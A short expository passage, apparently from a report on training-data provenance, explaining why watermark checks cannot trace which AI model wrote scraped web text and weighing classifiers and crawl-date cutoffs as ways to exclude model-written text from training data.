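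Nobody can enforce a rule about a particular teacher for scraped web text as a whole, because there is no record of which model wrote it and no supplier to hold responsible. Checking the text for watermarks would require access to every provider's key, since each provider has its own. Anthropic plans to offer a detection service for Claude's watermark, which would cover one provider. Even with every key, the developer would miss text from open models running without a watermark. Computing power is a smaller obstacle. *TextSeal* reports that its simplest watermark check takes 0.007 milliseconds per token, so 10 trillion tokens would take about 810 days on one machine, or less than a day on a thousand.

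Developers can still try to exclude model-written text in general. Armstrong's classifiers separated it from human writing almost perfectly, even after rewriting, but the human texts all came from company filings, which are far less varied than the web. A date limit is cruder but easier to apply, because a crawl records when it collected each page. A developer could take general web text only from crawls made before chatbots became common, and get newer facts from sources whose authors it can identify.
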